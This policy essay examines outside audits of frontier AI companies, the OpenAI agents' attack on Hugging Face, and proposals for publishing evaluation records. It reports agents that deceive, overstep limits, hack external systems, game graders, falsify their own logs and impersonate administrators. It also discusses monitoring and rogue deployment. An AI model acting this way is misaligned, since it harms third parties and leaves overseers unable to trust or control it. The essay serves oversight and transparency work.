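Illinois's first mandatory audits are more than a year away. For now, outside assessors get internal access to a frontier developer only when the company invites them, and METR has taken part in nearly every such assessment that led to a public report.

METR first assessed individual models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports going back to March 2023. OpenAI or Anthropic cooperated on 12 of them, and METR produced the other three, on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free access and computing credits. In 2026 it shifted to assessing how the companies themselves use their models.

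### Four companies at once

In February 2026, METR began a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. Each also answered questions about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the company's approval to publish any confidential facts, and published the overall findings in May.

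METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises evidence on whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR looked at the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge the agents' capabilities. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were clearly worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

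To assess motive, METR relied on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and on cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks meant to measure a model's tendencies. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

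Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which gave monitoring software useful text to analyze.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months. Less than four months after the assessment period ended, hundreds of OpenAI agents spent days on an unauthorised attack. OpenAI had started the runs itself, so this wasn't strictly a rogue deployment, but the staff in charge did not know what the agents were doing.

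The four companies had no right to approve the final text, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise confidential facts, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

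METR also chose to withhold some material. It dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a regulator would want when deciding which company to inspect first.

A METR researcher who worked on the report described the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so METR could ask about dangers it already had in mind but couldn't make an open request such as "describe your training process in detail". Its contacts passed the answers up to lawyers and communications staff, and METR got back what the researcher calls "a Very Official Response". A friend of the researcher compared the exercise to checking a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" For months,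 only a handful of METR employees could see and discuss all the material. When they could talk to other experts, a whole set of new considerations came up.

One question was whether any company's models could reason in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said no. By September, The Information was reporting that OpenAI's new Astra model revealed less of its thinking. The companies' answers may well have been true at the time. But METR's view that monitoring could work relied partly on them, and a company can change how its models reason soon after an assessor publishes.

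### Three weeks at each of two companies

David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, carrying out what was, according to Charnock and colleagues, the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise. METR (2026) describes his access to the relevant systems and information as substantial, and Anthropic's staff answered his questions throughout. He worked alone and had to keep a neutral expression in meetings with his manager at METR to avoid revealing how the assessment was going.

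The exercise at OpenAI ran from July 21 to August 11, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

In both exercises, the researchers found several new weaknesses that could have let agents get past parts of the company's monitoring.

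METR judged that none of Rein's findings severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It also thought that models of that time would have found it very hard to do what he did. Nobody was monitoring Rein's notes, whereas a model's written reasoning can be monitored. Anthropic had fixed some of the flaws by the time METR announced the exercise. The company received a 26-page report, some METR staff saw a redacted version, and the public got a short notice.

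Readers have less information in OpenAI's case. METR and Redwood published their broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the work ended. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The claim covers only production safeguards, so flaws may remain in systems that OpenAI uses only for research. The researchers had assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The system had therefore changed by the time the summary was published, and no outsider had tested the changes.

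### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes assessments of the risk from its own models and gives METR confidential evidence so that METR can review them. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that a misaligned model would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

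These reviews have sometimes led to changes. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and shared an unredacted copy with METR. On March 3 it sent METR a revised version, and METR (2026) reviewed both. METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research. Anthropic planned changes after that review, and METR wrote a second one to cover them. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion that this risk was very low.

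Anthropic's next risk report came out on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that it had no plans to ship. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that most coverage had missed the worst item, which was that from May 2025 to April 2026, conversations with the company's contractors ran without the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The headings in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) list further lapses that the company disclosed, such as training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such a list, since no law required it to tell the public most of this.

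On October 20, METR published its review of the section on misalignment. Its best guess was that the risk had been low, as Anthropic said. But METR thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

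A rating that depends on a model's limited ability no longer applies once a more capable model arrives. The October review covered the situation in mid-July, and METR had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release in September. The review therefore can't be taken as clearing the models Anthropic was using when it came out.

Anthropic showed METR some examples that it withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This didn't change the overall rating, but it probably helps explain why METR relied so little on safeguards in reaching it. Someone who read only the public version could have agreed that the risk was low but been wrong about why. They could also have expected the risk to stay low as models improved, assuming that monitoring would catch whatever went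 wrong.

The redactions made the company look better protected than it was, and outsiders know this only because METR had seen the missing material and was free to say so. There may still have been good security reasons to withhold the examples. On November 5, METR published a separate review of the same report's section on automated research.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in is the best-documented serious incident at a frontier developer, and it shows how long each group had to wait for information.

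| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 to 7 | OpenAI's security staff | Agents had been able to gain administrator access to an internal software store |
| July 13 | Hugging Face | An intruder was inside its systems, and it cut off access |
| July 16 | The public | An AI agent system had attacked Hugging Face, owner unknown |
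| July 20 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| July 21 | The press and public | OpenAI's role |
| By July 29 | The press and public | Hugging Face's detailed reconstruction of the attack |
| July 29 to August 16 | METR and Redwood Research | What the agents had done and the reasoning they had written down |
| August 5 | A security conference | OpenAI's own timeline, going back to May |
| August 26 | The public | The reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood |
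| September 30 | The US Senate | METR's written testimony |

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion into its systems from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

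OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. After its internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI's agents had used, and found that Hugging Face had already done so. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail from OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference.

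Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no company "working in secret" would solve AI safety alone. For more than a week, journalists had far more information from Hugging Face than from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven-bullet-point update that OpenAI published alongside it.

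Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between July 9 and July 13, according to passages quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It relied on its own system records and on logs the agents had left on a server they used for the attack. These records showed what the agents did, but the evidence of why they did it was in the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which OpenAI held.

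### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 29 that it was working with METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike, and that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, wrote up the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

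OpenAI had agreed to seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, the models' instructions, actions and reasoning, whether the models concealed what they did, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The investigation formally covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from July 7 or later.

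The first visit lasted about two days. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a fuller picture. The investigators received the complete record of the agents' message board late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, August 5 and 6, they tested how complete their evidence was. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then collected a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300, and invited the investigators back on August 15 and 16. The investigators estimated that the agents in this set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant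 messages.

The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. A report based on the two days first planned would have missed this, along with most of the agents involved. OpenAI had no obligation to invite the investigators back, and Wijk and colleagues credit it with being forthcoming, but it also decided when the visits would end.

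The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' written reasoning suggested that their aim was narrow. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. In all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did.

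These findings have an unusual weakness, because the three investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and were too long for three people to read in six days. The model made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a misleading description. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

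OpenAI could redact any confidential information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to their opening statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they mention.

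### What nobody outside could check

The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. Several of the most important questions therefore have only OpenAI's answer, or none:

- How the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's planned changes would prevent it.
- How badly the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, where they continued after July 13.
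- Whether they attacked other targets, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.
- Whether the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have caught the attack. OpenAI claims in its OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that they would have detected it as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought one type of safeguard would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not assess this.
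- How the main model behaves. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, so the investigators could not put a single question to it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the investigators had to leave out some details of how OpenAI had trained and used it. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution against another attack, but it also ruled out the most direct test of any explanation, which is to run the model again under slightly different conditions.

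METR had said in July that a thorough investigation would have independent researchers look for the causes in training and judge whether the planned fixes would address them. It accepted that this could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported, and suggested that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of this narrower kind. No public report shows that a thorough investigation has taken place.

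A few facts have support from more than one party. Hugging Face says it shut the agents out on July 13, and that date matches OpenAI's transcripts. This check was possible because the attack crossed from one company's systems into another's. No second company had records to compare when agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own network.

Chris Painter, METR's president, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident on September 30, more than 11 weeks after the attack ended. He also discussed patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents. METR had seen far more than it could publish under its agreement with OpenAI, so the senators may not have learned everything METR knew.

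### Goodwill, secrecy and timing

METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affects its work. In the four-company report, this need influenced the right to leave silently and how hard METR resisted redactions. During the Hugging Face investigation, the team knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases. Its worry is reasonable, because a company embarrassed by one report can refuse the next request. But readers should assume that these reports leave out some criticism that a fully independent inspector would have included. When METR criticises a company in public, as it did in October, the criticism carries extra weight for the same reason.

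Redaction is harder for readers to allow for because they can't see what was removed. METR's statements about whether anything important is missing help, but they depend on METR's judgement of what is important. The examples withheld in the case of Anthropic's August report did not affect the overall rating, but they did change METR's view of the company's monitoring. Readers would not have learned this from a statement that covered only the overall rating. Few people at METR are allowed to see the original material, so colleagues who could question a judgement call also don't know what it was based on.

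The teams have also been small. One person assessed Anthropic's monitoring, two assessed OpenAI's, and three investigated the break-in. The shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Relying so heavily on one organisation is also risky. METR reported two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer will want to be sure of that before sharing an unreleased model's raw reasoning.

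Investigators who arrive after an incident lose evidence as well as time. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the software store that the agents had been misusing, which erased the messages they had left there. This was a normal repair, made before anyone knew that an attack on another company would follow. The investigators later saw only one transcript from before that date. They also worked from a copy of the second message board that OpenAI made on July 20, when agents already had enough access to alter the board. The investigators thought tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

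An assessor already working at OpenAI in late May could have asked for those first messages while they still existed and asked the team that noticed them what it planned to do. Six METR employees have had that kind of continuing access at Anthropic since October. If agents there start behaving similarly, METR may be able to examine the evidence before anyone deletes it.

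## Publishing evaluation artefacts continuously

METR's six staff at Anthropic can see records of recent tests and incidents, but only because Anthropic invited them. Companies could also publish such records themselves. Under continuous disclosure, a company would release its evaluation artefacts (the scores, transcripts and other records of its tests) on a fixed schedule or soon after specified events, whether or not it ever released the model. The term covers several proposals, whose supporters disagree about what companies should publish, how soon and to whom.

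### What system cards leave out

Companies publish most of their test results in the system card that comes with a new model. In 2025, however, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Until Google published its results, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

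Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked companies' safety efforts, reviewed the published results that year and concluded that they mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. He mainly objected that the companies gave scores without explaining why those scores meant a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below its high-risk threshold and did not say what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 fell below its threshold for biological weapons, but mostly did not say what the thresholds for individual tests meant.

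These criticisms concern models and reports from the first half of 2025, and practice has improved since. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued at length for how its evidence supported its conclusion. METR also saw the unredacted drafts. According to METR's progress report of November 2025, its staff also contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM began with tests for chemical and biological weapons. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

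The gap between evidence and conclusion has not closed, however, as METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's latest risk report showed.

### Why release makes a poor deadline

Attaching disclosure to a launch is convenient because companies already test models and write system cards then, but launches are hurried. If a product can't ship until a report is ready, the report's writers come under heavy pressure to finish on time, whatever the quality, and safety researchers lose weeks to paperwork. That pressure is weaker for a quarterly report because no launch has to wait for it.

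A deadline at release also doesn't cover models that stay inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, the model had been told to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. No duty tied to release would have required OpenAI to tell anyone, and such a duty even gives a company with a worrying result a reason to keep the model for its own research.

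The difference between public and internal models can change conclusions about how fast AI is advancing. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blog commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's assessment to calculate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September.

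Brinton would go much further than disclosure and close the gap by letting companies use only publicly released models for their research and development. A company with a dangerous model would then have to choose between releasing it early and leaving it unused.

Making the start of internal use the trigger has its own problems, although it seems the obvious remedy. The rush would get worse, because the company's own researchers would be waiting for the model. Internal use may also have no clear beginning when a company trains, tests and uses successive checkpoints at the same time. Companies would resist having to describe unannounced models, especially if their rivals had no such duty.

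A narrower rule avoids some of these problems. It would apply only to an internal model clearly more capable than anything the company had released, and only after staff had used it for a set period. The company would then describe the model in its next quarterly report. A minimum level of capability would exempt harmless models.

Periodic reports have a weakness too. The latest one usually describes an older model than the one in use, so readers have to treat its results as evidence about the newer model. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards could handle a considerably better model, ideally any it might train in the next six months. But if capabilities advance twice as fast as the company planned for, a six-month margin lasts three months, and a quarterly report could arrive just as it runs out.

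### What could be published

A score is only the most compact of the records that companies could release.

| Record | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Dated scores for each checkpoint | When an ability appeared, and whether the company tested the version it was using |
| Thresholds, written down before the test | Whether the company moved the line after seeing the result |
| Task sets | Whether the test measures the danger it is meant to measure |
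| Settings, such as tools, time and number of attempts | Whether the model had a fair chance to show what it can do |
| Transcripts | Whether the model failed, refused, cheated or ran into a technical fault |
| Grading | Whether someone else would have scored the answers the same way |
| Incident logs | How often agents overstep their limits, and how soon staff notice |
| Figures on internal use | How much research AI does, and how closely people oversee it |
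| Dates of training runs | Whether a company paused when it said it would |

Evaluation settings deserve more attention than they get. Stein-Perlman collected two examples. On part of a test of AI research skill, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR had already got 0.51 from the predecessor, so the method affected the score far more than the change of model did. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, counting a single attempt per task, then recalculated with several attempts and got about 0.72. In either case, a reader who saw only the lower number would badly underestimate the model.

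Publishing thresholds matters because companies can reinterpret a test without saying so. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that models now did so well on one set of biology questions that a low score could no longer rule out danger. Its next report gave the results for Claude 4 as below the threshold, without mentioning the earlier judgement. There may have been a good explanation, but readers have to guess at it without a dated list of thresholds and the reasons for each change.

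Incident logs and figures on internal use would show outsiders a company's daily practice, which no test of a model covers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an AI coding agent at a frontier developer. Because the operational data is not public, the researchers used each method to find where the available information ran out, rather than attempt a definitive risk assessment.

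Anthropic has begun to publish some of this data. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so an outsider would need a sample of the rated tasks and their ratings to judge it.

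Publishing training dates would help people judge promises to slow down. In November 2026, Anthropic said it was moving the start of training for its next base model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. If Anthropic had published its training schedule beforehand, people could at least compare the announcement with it.

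### Who proposes what

Companies' own proposals have mostly stayed close to the system card. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a template for legislation, would require large developers to publish a summary of their test procedures, results and safeguards when they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability to an old one. They could withhold trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public, but would have to mark and justify each omission. Intentional falsehoods would be illegal. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations after giving the company 30 days to correct them. The framework would not give outsiders information about unreleased models, and a summary would not let them repeat the analysis.

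*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments run confidential national databases in which developers enter each qualifying model before public deployment. An entry would include the model's size, computing power, training data and security, along with the developer's test methods and results. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. To keep the burden low, they would mainly report what they already know. The government would fine companies a share of turnover for failing to comply, and require businesses to use only registered models. But registration is tied to public deployment, so a model that stays internal could remain off the register.

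METR wants more evidence about what happens inside companies. It addressed the general question in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which METR's *Updates* page dates to June 27, 2025. Its 2026 proposal on loss of control is more specific. In it, METR asks developers to work with it to produce and share evidence on three subjects:

- what internal incidents reveal about a model's goals, and whether training might be suppressing the signs of something worse;
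- whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
- how much AI is speeding up the growth of the company's own capabilities.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, makes the fullest argument for publishing the underlying evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims because most are too vague to prove or disprove. Researchers first need much more concrete evidence about the risk and what companies do about it. Cotra argues that publishing this evidence would let companies copy each other's safety methods, which is awkward for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. Readers could also judge whether an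 assessor had done a good job or gone easy on the company that hosted it.

The most radical version comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its *Plan A*, the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. Its AI 2040 scenario compares four regimes.

| Regime | What leaves the research datacentres | Guess at the share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, to everyone | 67% |
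| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, partly redacted, plus researchers going home and weights for serving users | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only the weights, while researchers and auditors stay inside | 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | Not applicable |

The group prefers total research transparency, in which code, experiments and agents' reasoning would be public but the weights and much of the training data would stay secret. A cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make the weights very slow to steal. Anyone could buy computing time in the same datacentres and run experiments on a model in the middle of training, so outsiders who doubted a test result could repeat the test. The percentages are rough guesses, and the group says it has no expertise in security. It accepts that methods would leak because it worries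 more about bad regulation than about secret projects that might use the stolen methods.

Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, writes that if total transparency had been in place for METR's four-company report, METR would not have had to justify each question in advance and could have discussed the evidence with anyone from the first day. But she notes that the companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited regime built on outside auditing. That seems right, since total transparency makes sense only as part of a treaty, and no such treaty exists.

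### When, to whom and in how much detail

Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whom Transformer quotes, wants companies to disclose a dangerous capability close to the time when they notice it, so that society can prepare. That calls for a rule triggered by events. Such a rule is fast, but it works only for events that someone defined in advance, and the company usually decides whether one has happened. A report on fixed dates is slower and can include things that no rule anticipated. The two work well together: a short notice when a model crosses a threshold, followed by fuller records at the end of the quarter. (The quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues want from embedded assessors could come out at the same time.)

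Some delay before publication is useful. Staff need time to check a surprising score, because a faulty grader can produce a false alarm. If a model has found flaws in widely used software, the people who maintain it need to fix them before anyone publishes the transcripts. Delay also lets a company keep a launch secret, which lowers its resistance to publishing. A wait of a few months may be acceptable while progress is steady, but not when a model can help build its successor in that time.

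Different records can go to different audiences. A company could publish a score, give the matching transcripts to vetted researchers and send details of a safeguard's weakness only to a government. Vetted researchers can judge a biology test that would be dangerous to publish, and officials can compel answers where the law gives them that power. But a small group may miss what a larger one would notice. The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, had too little time to read most of the transcripts themselves. The public also can't know whether officials understood what they received.

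Readers can form their own view of an evaluation only if enough detail is published. Otherwise, they have to accept someone else's. After assessing four companies, METR wanted clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and to the public. Its later study of Anthropic shows how much evidence can be withheld without them. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

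METR could at least list the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. A disclosure law could require the same of companies. A reader who sees "score withheld, biology test, March 3" learns much less than they would from the score, but knows what to ask for.

### How long outsiders would wait

Suppose that on January 10, 2027, a model crosses a company's danger threshold in a test. Staff begin using the model on January 15, and the company releases it on June 1. The table shows when outsiders would learn of the result under different rules, assuming the company obeys them and needs no extra time to prepare its report.

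| Rule | Outsiders learn on | Days after the test | Days of internal use by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report at release | June 1 | 142 | 137 |
| Quarterly report | March 31 | 80 | 75 |
| Notice within 15 days | January 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Report at release, but the model stays internal | Never | – | – |

The long wait in the first row is realistic. It is shorter than the wait for GPT-4, and Anthropic's chief executive later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*.

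The quarterly figure depends partly on when in the quarter the result arrives. A result from March 30 would come out the next day, but one from April 1 would not come out until June 30, 90 days later. If the company took a month to prepare each report, the January 10 result would appear on April 30, after 110 days. The 15-day rule doesn't have this problem, but the 15 days start with the test. If the company tests only every three months, the model may already have had the ability for most of that time.

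None of these rules would have led to disclosure before staff started using the model, because internal use began only five days after the test. That would take a duty to disclose before internal use, which has all the difficulties of using internal deployment as a trigger. Still, ten days of internal use before disclosure is much better than 137, since the model could have done a good deal of work on its successor in the longer period.

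California's existing 15-day deadline would not apply, because a bad test result is not a critical safety incident. The public would get nothing until June, though Cal OES might receive a confidential summary of the risk after about three months if the company was large and kept to the usual schedule.

Disclosure of incidents can be delayed as long as disclosure of test results. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. From May 26, 2026, some of them posed as one of its administrators. The public learned of this in early September. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months. OpenAI's new framework for reporting misalignment sets deadlines for simpler cases that are close to the 15-day rule in the example, but it is voluntary and covers model behavior rather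 than test scores.

Knowing results earlier helps only if somebody uses them. Biosecurity officials could start preparing on January 25, and assessors could ask who had access to the model. Stein-Perlman, though interested in better reporting, doubted that test results much affected companies' own decisions or helped governments much. He wrote before California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws. If results were public, an attorney general could now compare them with a company's safety framework.

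### What publication would cost

The risk of misuse is the clearest reason to withhold evaluation material. A transcript of a model passing a test on biological weapons may contain the instructions the test was checking for, and a log of a failed safeguard may help an attacker defeat it. This risk justifies restricting certain transcripts and tasks, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the test's date, score or threshold, because none of these would help anyone make a weapon.

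Companies worry more about rivals. Scores for each checkpoint would show competitors how quickly a training run was improving, and perhaps which methods were working. Even so, both leading American developers recently published measures of their pretraining progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record. He admitted that it gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's equivalent and called the exchange valuable because companies rarely share such data.

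The measure shows how well a model predicts text before any later training. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and recently to about 0.76, a level at which its models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

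This disclosure shows both the promise and the limits of publishing numbers. A company's score depends on its data and on how it divides text into tokens, so readers can't simply compare Anthropic's curve with OpenAI's. The measure also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, so someone who watched only this curve would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in between came from later training.

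Still, a direct competitor responded in kind to Pachocki's post within two weeks, so a company may lose less by going first than it fears. A law that applied to every frontier developer in a country would remove the disadvantage among them, but not against developers in countries without such a law.

Publishing test questions can ruin the test, because later models may be trained on them and score well by remembering the answers. The same applies to OpenAI's loss figures. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training. If it published the sample so that others could check the result, it could no longer trust the measurement on future models trained on public text. Companies could publish a few examples of each type of task, give the full set to vetted researchers, and release old tasks once they have replaced them.

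Most test records already exist as computer files, so the work of publishing them is mainly checking for dangerous or confidential material. Even Cotra's team, whose guiding aim in the Hugging Face investigation was openness, explained its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. A standard form such as STREAM would reduce the work, and publishing quarterly would spread it more evenly than publishing at launch.

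The most awkward drawback of publication is that it gives companies a reason not to test. A company that must announce every dangerous result within 15 days might test less often, give the model too few attempts, or stop before the model reached the threshold. It might also keep its more revealing experiments informal to avoid creating an official record. Testing was already weak when companies had no such duty, as the scores of 0.24 and 0.51 show.

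The rule should therefore set the tests as well as the deadline. Regulators could require a minimum set of evaluations at fixed points in training, with enough time and tools to show the most the model can do. For any test it skipped, the company would publish a blank entry and explain why. This would also stop a company from delaying the start of the 15-day deadline by postponing a test. A company could still deliberately put little effort into the tests, so an assessor would have to repeat some of them, and outsiders would need proof that the published records were complete.

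### What this adds to whistleblowing

If a company has to publish a bad result on a known date, no employee has to accuse a colleague or risk a job, a visa or unvested equity to get it out. An engineer wouldn't have to hire a lawyer to find out whether they count as a covered employee under SB 53. With routine publication, outsiders would also see results that no insider thought worth reporting, or that only became alarming when compared across several companies.

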